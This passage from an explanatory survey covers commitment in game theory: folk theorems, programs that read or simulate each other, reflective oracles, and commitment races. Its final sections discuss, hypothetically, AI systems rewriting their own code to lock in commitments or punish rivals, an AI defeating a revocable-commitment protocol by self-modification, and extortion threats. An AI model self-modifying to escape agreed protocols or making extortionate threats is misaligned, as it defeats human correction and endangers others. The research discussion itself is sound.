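where *S*_*T* is her state at time *T* and *s*₀ is where she starts. Among these policies, she wants the one with the smallest maximum regret. Her regret in an environment is the difference between the reward she expects there and the most she could have expected while keeping the commitment if she had known the environment from the start. Neither requirement involves a prior over the environments.

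Learning makes it harder to say what keeping the commitment requires. Suppose she promises to reach a target with probability 0.8. Her first step takes her with equal probability to a good position, from which she can reach the target for certain, or a bad one, from which her best chance is 0.6. Her overall chance is therefore 0.8. After that step, no plan can achieve the original figure from the bad position, and if she accepted a 20% chance of missing the target from the good position to earn more reward, her overall chance would fall to 0.7. Zhang and colleagues therefore have her calculate, for each environment that is still possible, the chance of success that her old plan would give her from her present position. She may adopt any new plan that does at least as well in each of them. This lets her use what she has learned without breaking the promise as judged from the start.

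They tested the method on a problem with two states, A and B. In either state the agent can move to the other for no reward, perform a familiar act worth 2 in A and 3 in B, or perform an unfamiliar act worth 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B. She starts in A and must end there. The table gives the maximum regret for different numbers of steps. "Looking ahead" means planning how to respond to what she learns in the early steps.

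| Method | 5 steps | 9 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the worst shortfall on the next reward | 5 | 13 | 21 |
| Best plan for some single environment | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| No looking ahead | 6 | 15 | 22 |
| Looking ahead one or two steps | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Looking ahead three or more steps | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Looking ahead one step, replanning after each | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With enough steps, the best methods try the unfamiliar act in both states, repeat whichever act has the highest reward and return to A in time. In the worst case, the unfamiliar act is worth 1 in A and 0 in B. Over 13 steps, the agent then earns 1 from trying it in A, nothing from moving to B and trying it there, 27 from performing the familiar act in B nine times, and nothing from moving back, for a total of 28. If she had known the rewards, she could have performed the familiar act in B eleven times and earned 33, so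 her regret is 5.

Looking further ahead does not always help. In a maze with an unknown number of slippery cells, where moves sometimes fail, the agent's regret was higher when she looked far ahead than when she looked a moderate distance. Zhang and colleagues had restricted her to plans that do not randomise, to keep the calculation manageable. They think that responding to chance events early on gave her some of the benefit of randomising. They prove that looking further ahead cannot increase the maximum regret of the best plan if all possible environments have the same transition probabilities.

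This agent has an easier task than Alice or the person betting on π, because she has a complete list of possible environments and enough computing time to find a good plan. Zhang and colleagues do not consider predictors, but one can apply their standard of regret to the earlier cases. In counterfactual mugging, the maximum regret is $100 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so the agent should pay. In Bomb, it is $100 for taking the right-hand box and almost $1 billion for taking the left-hand box, so she should take the right-hand box. Many people would welcome both answers, and neither requires a prior. But the standard ignores probabilities, so it also implies that she should pay the $100 even if the chance of heads had been one in a trillion.

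## Commitments that depend on other agents' commitments

Many commitments depend on what other agents commit to. A buyer's signature binds her only if the seller signs too, and some shops advertise that they will match any competitor's price. Other commitments, such as an agent's promise to free up a tool by noon, stay the same whatever anyone else promises.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, classify commitments in two ways. A commitment is *unilateral* if it takes effect when one agent makes it, and *multilateral* if it takes effect only when several agents agree. It is *unconditional* if it settles what an agent will do regardless of the others, and *conditional* if its content depends on what they do or commit to.

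Sometimes one agent's unconditional commitment is enough to secure cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues imagine a driver who wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room for her unless she is going to stay in his lane, so she can get across if she can commit to moving on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent's unconditional commitment is not enough. Each cell of the table lists Row's payoff first.

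| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without commitments, both players defect and get 1. If Row commits to cooperating and Column can see this, Column gets 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, so she defects and Row gets 0. If Row commits to defecting, she still gets 1. Row therefore gains nothing by restricting her own acts, although doing so helped in Ishii's game, where Column wanted to match her. Letting both players commit doesn't help. If both committed to cooperating, either could have got 3 instead of 2 by committing to nothing and defecting.

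A conditional commitment works easily if Column acts first. Suppose Row has bound herself to copy whatever Column does. Column then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. But when the players act simultaneously, Row has no act to copy.

### Commitments that refer to each other

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows that two commitments can fail to determine an outcome when each depends on the act that the other produces. If both players commit to matching each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments, and nothing determines which will happen. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome fits. Similarly, if two retailers both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both promises, because each price would have to be $50 lower than the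 other.

Row could try to respond to Column's commitment instead of her act, by committing to cooperate if Column commits to cooperate if Row commits to cooperate, and so on. Specifying Row's commitment fully requires a list of the commitments open to Column. But Column's commitments respond to Row's, so each player's list depends on the other's.

No list of commitments can include every possible response. If Column has *n* possible commitments, Row can answer them with "cooperate" or "defect" in 2^*n* ways. Column would then need a commitment for every way of answering those 2^*n*, so she would need far more than the *n* she started with.

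Howard dealt with this in 1971 by arranging commitments in levels, with the rules at each level responding only to the rules one level down. If each player has two acts, there are four rules for responding to an act, 16 rules for responding to those rules, and 65,536 at the next level. The hierarchy never ends, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that it found few applications because of its complexity.

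### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues do not try to include every response. They give each player a set of *devices*, *D*₁ and *D*₂, and a table that specifies what both players do for each pair of devices:

$$R : D_1 \times D_2 \to S_1 \times S_2,$$

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the players' acts in the original game. Each device responds to the other player's device, never to the act that the device selects. Any table of this kind gives exactly one outcome for every pair, so there is no circularity left to resolve. The retailers' advertisements become well defined if each consists of a posted price and a rule that applies to the competitor's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

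One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. The spouses may also act for themselves. With the payoffs above, the game becomes:

| Row's choice | Column hires flexible | Column hires tough | Column cooperates herself | Column defects herself |
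|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hire flexible** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Hire tough** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate herself** | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect herself** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for Row than her other choices, and it is better when Column also hires one. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither can gain by changing her choice alone, so their choices are a *Nash equilibrium*. Even a follower of CDT, who would defect against her own copy, can recommend hiring a flexible lawyer, because Row's choice of lawyer affects what Column's lawyer does.

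The last two rows make the arrangement voluntary. A spouse who acts for herself can do either, and no lawyer can tell in advance which she will choose, so the other side treats her the same in both cases. Nobody has to commit, unlike the firm, which lost money because it had to choose one of two restrictions.

Kalai and colleagues prove the *commitment folk theorem*, which holds that for every finite two-player game there is a single voluntary set of devices whose equilibria yield every payoff pair that is feasible and individually rational. A pair is *feasible* if it is an average, with any weights, of the payoff pairs in the original table. It is *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the other were trying to minimise her payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1, so the pairs that meet both conditions fill the four-sided region with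 corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1).

The proof constructs the devices. Each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback act. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick an outcome. Otherwise, both players perform their fallback acts.

Suppose both players submit the plan "cooperate together with probability 0.75, and otherwise Row cooperates while Column defects", with defection as the fallback. If Row's number is 0.7 and Column's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so both cooperate. On average Row gets 1.5 and Column gets 2.25. Row would prefer better terms, but if she alone submits a different plan, she gets at most 1. If Column picks her number at random, Row also cannot influence the draw, because the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0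 and 1 whatever number Row picks.

Conditional commitments can also carry information. In another of their examples, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and two players must both be there to dig it up. The players live at two of the places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at her own home. Without communication, they can find it at most two times in three. Suppose each can use a "stubborn" device, which commits her to staying home, or a "flexible" one, which commits her to going to her partner's home if the partner is stubborn and to the third place if the partner is also flexible. If each uses the stubborn device when the treasure is at her home and the flexible one otherwise, they always find it. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theorem to games in which players hold private information when they commit.

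### Programs that read each other

Kalai and colleagues say that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. Computer programs are a more concrete kind of device. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and then acts for her. A *program equilibrium*, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it, is a set of programs such that no player can do better by changing only her own. The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is called CliqueBot:

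```
Given the other program's code:
    if it is identical to this program's code, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

CliqueBot only compares two texts, so it always halts. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one player submits a different program instead, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so both submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove another folk theorem, which covers every individually rational payoff that players can reach by randomising independently. Joint randomisation can sometimes achieve more. Suppose two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, each gets 0. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. When they choose independently, the highest equal payoff they can expect is 3.125 each, which they reach by each giving way with probability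 3/8. The devices of Kalai and colleagues can select one player to give way, with equal probability, so that each expects 5.

CliqueBot is also brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two slightly different versions of it will defect against each other. One extra space in the code would be enough. A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. But if each program has to predict what the other will do, the earlier circularity returns, and the two may never finish.

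### Proving what the other program will do

One solution is to look for a proof of limited length. The program DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", works as follows:

```
Given the other program's code:
    look for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other
        program will cooperate with this one
    if there is such a proof, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
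```

DupocBot's search always ends because there are only finitely many texts of *k* symbols or fewer. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The search covers only what the other program will actually do, so it doesn't require assuming that DupocBot's own code returns something else.

It is harder to see what happens when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, since it will cooperate only if it finds a proof that it will cooperate. One might expect the search to fail and both copies to defect. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that they cooperate if *k* is large enough. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic:

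1. Let *X* be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If a proof of *X* with at most *k* symbols exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *X* true. The proof system can establish this from the code.
3. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true", it can prove *X*.
4. In a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, the proof of *X* fits within *k* symbols when *k* is large. DupocBot finds it and cooperates.

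In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify a particular proof system for such programs and check their results with Lean, software that verifies proofs. They also settle a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. With the same limit *k*, both searches therefore succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, contradicting both proofs. Both searches therefore fail, whatever *k* is, so DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

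This result shows a drawback of relying on proofs. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot cannot prove this within its limit and so defects. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible in practice to prove anything about a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces the proof search with a language model that reads the other player's code and infers what it does. That makes the idea practical for more programs, but because the language model can misjudge the code, the program is no longer guaranteed never to cooperate with a defector.

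### Simulating the other program

A program can also run the other program to predict its action. If both do this, each simulation starts another, without end. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld avoided this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

When two such programs play each other, each simulation has probability ε of being the last. The chain of simulations therefore ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or nine if ε is 0.1. The last simulated program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players get 2. A player whose program always defects against this one gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2 when ε is 0.1. No other program averages more than 2 against it as long as ε is at most one half.

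A single simulation may not be enough in other games. Suppose Ann has $3 and can keep it or send it to Ben. Sending doubles the money, and Ben can then keep all $6 or return $4 and keep $2. If Ann's program simulates Ben's once and sends the money when the simulation is fair, Ben can submit a program that is greedy with probability *g*. He then expects (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*) dollars. When *g* is 1/4, this is $2.25, more than the $2 he gets by always being fair. Cooper and colleagues have Ann's program simulate Ben's twice and send the money only if both runs are fair. Ben then expects (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*) dollars, which is highest when *g* is zero. These programs need no random stopping, since Ben's program can return "fair" without simulating Ann's.

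With three players, Oesterheld's method may never stop. A program that simulates both of the others with probability 0.9 starts 1.8 simulations on average, and each of these does the same, so the number of simulations tends to grow and the process has only a 1 in 9 chance of ever stopping. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers, *T*, come before the first one below ε. If *T* is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, but removes numbers from the start of the sequence it passes to them, so that they find a smaller *T*. This limits the nesting of simulations to a depth of *T*. The programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game and respond to its earlier rounds. They can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the others could hold her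 down to. The expected running time is finite if the programs store results instead of repeating the same simulations.

Without the shared sequence, these programs achieve less. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who divide some gold. If all cooperate, they get 10 pieces each. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it using separate random numbers, so each hires a lawyer with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate actually does. The probability that both hire lawyers is therefore at most 9/16. At that maximum, the first pirate averages 11.19 when she defects and 9.44 when she cooperates, or 10.75 overall. If the other two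 punished her by defecting, she would still average about 10.66, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot sustain full cooperation among these pirates if the programs do not punish others by refusing to halt. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain is an open question.

All these programs also depend on players being able to inspect each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only a belief about which program they are facing. If every player can secretly replace her program with one that looks the same to the other side but does whatever she likes, deterministic choices of program can sustain only the outcomes sustainable in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, testing a program on sample inputs does not deter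 its owner from making it defect on all other inputs. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation.

### Predicting an agent who is predicting you

Limited proofs and random stopping get particular programs to finish, but they do not give agents a general way to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why no ordinary computer program could do so. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code. If the first is going to choose heads and the second predicts this, the second will choose tails. If the first predicts that, it will choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to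 choose heads. No pair of choices is consistent with both predictions being right.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with an imaginary device, a *reflective oracle*, which sometimes answers at random. An agent can ask it whether a machine *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, even if *M* itself consults the oracle. The oracle must satisfy

$$P(M \text{ returns } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{"yes"}, \qquad P(M \text{ returns } 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{"no"},$$

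and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. Consider a machine that asks whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half and then does the opposite of the answer. The oracle says "yes" half the time, so the machine returns 1 half the time, and neither condition is violated. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that satisfies both conditions for all such machines.

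An agent can use the oracle to follow CDT. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be the expected utilities of her two acts, on a scale from 0 to 1. She describes a machine that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than one half. It is if act 1 is better, so she does what the answer indicates. In Matching Pennies, both agents choose heads half the time. In general, agents who reason this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to play it.

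The oracle makes mutual prediction consistent but does not make agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. Dividing the payoffs by 3 to fit the scale gives a probability of 2/3 in the formula, so each agent defects. The agents could reach (2, 2) only by choosing conditional programs instead of single acts, or by following a theory other than CDT.

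*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents who learn about each other. An agent who updates on evidence can learn another's strategy only if her prior gives it some probability. Such a prior is hard to find when the other agent is also learning and his best strategy depends on hers. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable priors over the class. In a known game that repeats forever, agents who play these best responses end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, although there is no way to compute how close the approximation is at any point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*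 (2025) develops a variant in which the oracle answers questions about the agent's own method of prediction.

All the agents in these models must consult the same oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle already determines which one the agents play. Agents built separately would have no obvious reason to settle on the same equilibrium.

### Learning to commit

Agents might instead learn which commitments to make. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) have each agent propose an act for herself, then say whether she commits to the proposals after seeing them all. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry out the proposals. Otherwise, each acts as she likes. Each agent's commitment depends on all the others, but this avoids the circularity, and nobody has to reveal her code, because a proposal is only an act and the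 reply is only yes or no.

Each agent learns separate policies for proposing, committing and acting, and tries to maximise only its own reward. During training, it accounts for how its proposal changes the probability that the others will commit. An optional term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

Zhu and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives. In the first, agents learned independently with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the second, a mediator trained to maximise the agents' total reward could act for them, with or without constraints to keep them willing to use it. In the third, agents could agree on contracts that transferred rewards between them. The payoffs in their Prisoner's Dilemma are those in the table above minus 3, so mutual cooperation gives a total of −2 and mutual defection −4.

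| Method | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Mutual cooperation, total −2 |
| Mediator without constraints | Second-best performance |
| Mediator with constraints | Settled on neither cooperation nor defection |
| Reward-transfer contracts | Mutual defection, total −4 |
| Independent learning | Mutual defection, total −4 |

These results are averages over ten training runs. The agents using voluntary commitment learned to propose cooperation and commit to it with a probability close to 1, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. They rejected proposals from a partner who always proposed to defect. A version in which each agent had to estimate the others' policies also reached cooperation, but fluctuated more during training.

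In a longer game, two agents started at opposite ends of a row of cells and moved for 16 steps. Each gained 1 for every cell it had advanced and lost 2 for every cell the other had advanced. The committing agents learned to stay back, which gave a total reward of zero. The other methods did not find this solution.

A third game offered no agreement that benefited both players in a single round. Both got 0 if they made the same choice, and otherwise one got 2 and the other −1. When agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gave each a total of 1 every two rounds. Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents who could contribute to a common pool, where each agent does better individually by contributing nothing. With the extra penalty term, the agents agreed to the joint proposals more than 99% of the time at every group size.

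These experiments show that self-interested learners can find a good conditional commitment when the environment enforces it, but not that they would choose well among competing agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are in identical positions, so cooperating is an obvious deal, and the penalty term steers them towards proposals that benefit everyone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the negotiation game.

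### Which commitment to offer

The folk theorems have a similar limitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the devices of Kalai and colleagues can sustain (2, 2), but also (1, 1), (1.5, 2.25) and infinitely many other payoff pairs. Kalai and colleagues accept that players need a great deal of coordination to reach any particular equilibrium. They compare the players to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the buyer and seller would probably choose the same contract if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding.

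A designer could offer fewer contracts. In a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims to prove that a suitable protocol can always ensure an efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. Efficiency rules out mutual defection, but (2, 2), (1.5, 2.25) and (2.25, 1.5) are all efficient, and the players disagree about which is best.

Row needs probabilities for which device Column will submit before she can use expected utility to choose her own. Suppose both know that only two plans are worth considering, one giving Row 2.25 and Column 1.5, the other giving Row 1.5 and Column 2.25. If they submit different plans, both defect and get 1. If Row assigns probability *q* to Column submitting the plan that favours Column, submitting that plan is worth 1 + 0.5*q* to Row, and submitting the one that favours her is worth 1 + 1.25(1 − *q*).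 Row should therefore submit the plan that favours her unless *q* is above 5/7 (about 0.71), and the same calculation applies to Column. If each thinks the other equally likely to submit either plan, both will submit the plan that favours themselves and get 1 each.

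## Races to commit first

Row and Column get only 1 each because neither knows which plan the other will submit. If Row could fix her plan first and show it to Column, Column would submit the same plan to get 1.5 instead of 1, and Row would get 2.25. Column could do the same to Row. In a *commitment race* like this, each agent gains by committing before she learns what the others have committed to.

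### Two drivers

Chicken, which Alice played earlier against a daring predictor, becomes a race when both drivers can commit. It then has the two-stage form that Zhu and colleagues call a commitment game. Suppose Alice and Bob can each lock their steering wheel before the start, or wait and see what the other does. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has locked the wheel. If both wait, they compromise. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

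| | Bob commits | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice commits** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Alice waits** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

If Bob commits with probability *q*, committing is worth 4(1 − *q*) to Alice, and waiting is worth 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*), which equals 3 − *q*. She should therefore commit when *q* is below 1/3.

The game has two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other waits, but the drivers are in identical positions and can't tell which of them should commit. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with probability 1/3. They crash one time in nine, and each gets about 2.67 on average instead of 3. The whole loss comes from the crashes, because every other outcome gives the drivers a total of 6.

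Drivers commit less often when crashes are worse. If a crash costs each driver 97, committing is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 97*q*, which beats waiting only when *q* is below 1/100. In the symmetric equilibrium, the drivers then crash once in 10,000 games and average 2.99 each. But this assumes that each driver knows how likely the other is to commit. If both put the probability at 0.5%, committing seems to be worth about 3.5 and waiting about 3, so both commit and crash.

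### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that consequentialists have a reason to commit before they even think about what others will do. By consequentialists he means agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and ignore, for example, whether their present options result from a threat. Such agents are both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation enough. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

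An agent commits "first" if she commits before she works out what the others will do, whatever the time on the clock. Suppose Bob can predict Alice, and locks his wheel if and only if he expects her to work out his choice before making her own. Alice then does better by committing without thinking about him. If she works out his choice, she finds that he has locked his wheel, so she swerves and gets 2. If she locks her wheel without thinking about him, he waits and she gets 4.

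Agents who commit this early may end up fighting even if they mean well. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and cannot avoid all-out war.

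The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most she could gain. Suppose Row and Column must divide 100 acres, and Column has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of the most she could use, which is 66.7 acres for Row and 33.3 for Column. If Row follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and Column follows Nash, their demands total 116.7 acres, and each thinks the other is bullying her.

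Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit early, before they are capable enough to foresee this and make better commitments. They would all be better off if everyone learned more first, but each does better by committing before the others. An AI system could also commit more easily than a person, by altering its own code.

One reader objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it, so Alice can protect herself by wearing a blindfold. If Bob knows that she cannot see his wheel, he knows that locking it will not make her swerve. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look is much like making a commitment, since Alice commits herself to acting on what she already believes. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they face the same table as before, with "go straight" in place of "commit" and "swerve" in place of "wait", and they still crash in one case in nine.

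### Counterfactual blackmail

An agent can also race to make a threat, or to become immune to one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it helps agents cooperate but also enables extortion and brinkmanship. For example, in what Soares and Fallenstein call *counterfactual blackmail*, a researcher threatens a trading program with a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays her $100 million.

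Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who chooses policies can always imitate one who responds to each observation, but not the other way round. Here the better policy is to refuse, because the researcher foresees the refusal and does not release the virus.

This result depends on the assumption that the researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when she is quite sure the program will pay. Suppose instead that she might have committed, before examining the program, to release the virus whatever she predicts. The table gives the program's payoff first, in millions of dollars.

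| | Researcher gives up if she predicts refusal | Researcher ignores refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program pays** | −100, 100 | −100, 100 |
| **Program refuses** | 0, 0 | −150, −150 |

If the program assigns probability *r* to the researcher ignoring refusals, refusing costs it 150*r* million dollars on average and paying costs $100 million. It should therefore refuse unless *r* is above 2/3.

If a fraction *s* of programs pay, ignoring refusals earns the researcher 100*s* − 150(1 − *s*) million dollars on average, which is positive when *s* is above 0.6. But if she examines each program and threatens only those that will pay, she earns 100*s* million and risks nothing. Ignoring refusals is better for her only if it makes some programs pay that would otherwise refuse. Each side therefore wants to fix its policy first and have the other adapt to it, as in Chicken. If neither adapts, each loses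 $150 million.

The desert island case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains a similar conflict. The enslaved person gets free by becoming someone who ignores threats, but this works only because the person with the bomb has, in Parfit's word, "foolishly" not threatened to disregard such a change.

### Refusing to reward a commitment

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. In his example, two players can share $10 if they agree on a division and otherwise get nothing. He considers $5 fair. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. The same method works for any larger demand of *d* dollars if he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/*d*. The other player then cannot gain by demanding more than $5, however early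 she commits to it.

Alice can use this method in Chicken. If she sees that Bob has committed, she drives straight with a probability slightly above 1/4. Bob then gets slightly less than 3 on average by committing, so he does better by waiting. If he commits anyway, she averages about 1.5, compared with 2 if she always swerved.

The method also limits the damage when agents honestly disagree about what is fair. If Row demands 66.7 acres and Column thinks Row's fair share is 50, Column agrees with probability just under 3/4. Row can then expect about 50 acres and Column about 25. On average they waste a quarter of the land, which is much better than all-out war.

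The deterrent works only if the other agent adapts to it. Martín Soto objected that the other agent might try to make Yudkowsky adapt instead. Suppose Bob thinks $6 is his fair share and punishes people more the further their idea of fairness is from his. Alice has an incentive to adopt Bob's idea, just as her own rule gives Bob an incentive to ask for less. Whether she should try to influence Bob or adapt to him depends on which of them she thinks will give way.

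Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents would not give their opponents an incentive to outsmart them in this way. Soto agreed that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, but asked why most would. A new superintelligence that believes others will simulate it and give way has a reason to be stubborn.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), also expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are too confident. Agents may all want an outcome that wastes nothing and still insist on different outcomes of that kind. He sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to use similar enough procedures to make compatible demands. An agent with extreme preferences or priors may also find the risk of conflict worth taking.

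Kokotajlo is more hopeful, because he expects many agents to have some defence against exploitation. Suppose a fraction *f* of drivers always go straight when their opponent has committed, and the rest swerve. Committing is then worth 4(1 − *f*), while waiting among uncommitted drivers is worth 3, so committing stops being worthwhile once *f* is above 1/4. This calculation helps only agents who already know *f* roughly, and the race gives them a reason to commit before they find out.

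### Commitments that stay revocable for a time

Another way to prevent crashes is to change how agents commit. Under the *boomerang protocol*, every commitment has a trial period in which the agent can still revoke it. The protocol needs a shared system that records when each agent made a commitment, such as an international body or a blockchain, which is a public record kept jointly by many computers. Its main rules are:

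1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a final decision to keep or revoke the commitment, in a coded form that others cannot read until afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment.
3. An agent can make her final decision depend on another agent's only if her own commitment becomes binding later.

Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice commits to driving straight one second after the start, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Bob can now submit the decision "revoke mine if Alice keeps hers". With the payoffs in the first table, this gives him 2 if she keeps her commitment and 4 if she revokes it. Keeping his commitment unconditionally would give him 0 or 4, so the conditional decision is never worse for him. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her commitment and gets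 4.

The coded decisions are meant to prevent a second race. Without them, Bob could immediately announce that he would never revoke, and Alice would have to give way even though she had committed first.

A fourth rule lets the agents improve on a hasty outcome by making Alice's decision depend on a later commitment by Bob, if he permits this and she accepts. In the protocol's example, a crash is worth −100 to each driver, swerving is worth −20, and driving straight while the other swerves is worth 10. Bob proposes that they both stop, and that he publicly declare Alice the tougher driver and pay her 1. This leaves him with −1 instead of −20 and her with 11 instead of 10.

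Agents still race to commit first under this protocol, because the first to commit gets 4 and the other gets 2. But if Bob loses the race, he can still avoid a crash, so he gets only 2 less than if he had won. A greater problem is that he may have reasons to keep his commitment that aren't in the table. If he crashes today, he may gain a reputation for never giving way, and future opponents may swerve. He could also announce his decision and pay a trusted third party to submit it for him, which would make it credible before the delay ends.

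The protocol's designer thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to adopt it, since agents must find it easier or more credible to commit inside the system than outside it. Before submitting anything, an AI system could rewrite itself so that it never revokes a commitment. The protocol also needs a shared clock. In Kokotajlo's races, agents might only be predicting each other, and there might be no record of who committed first.

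### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a solution for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, that does not need a shared clock. The post argues that such an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, commit to that, and then simulate the other agent to learn that agent's commitment. It must commit before running the simulation, and before it has done so much computing that others can no longer simulate it, but according to the post neither deadline is urgent.

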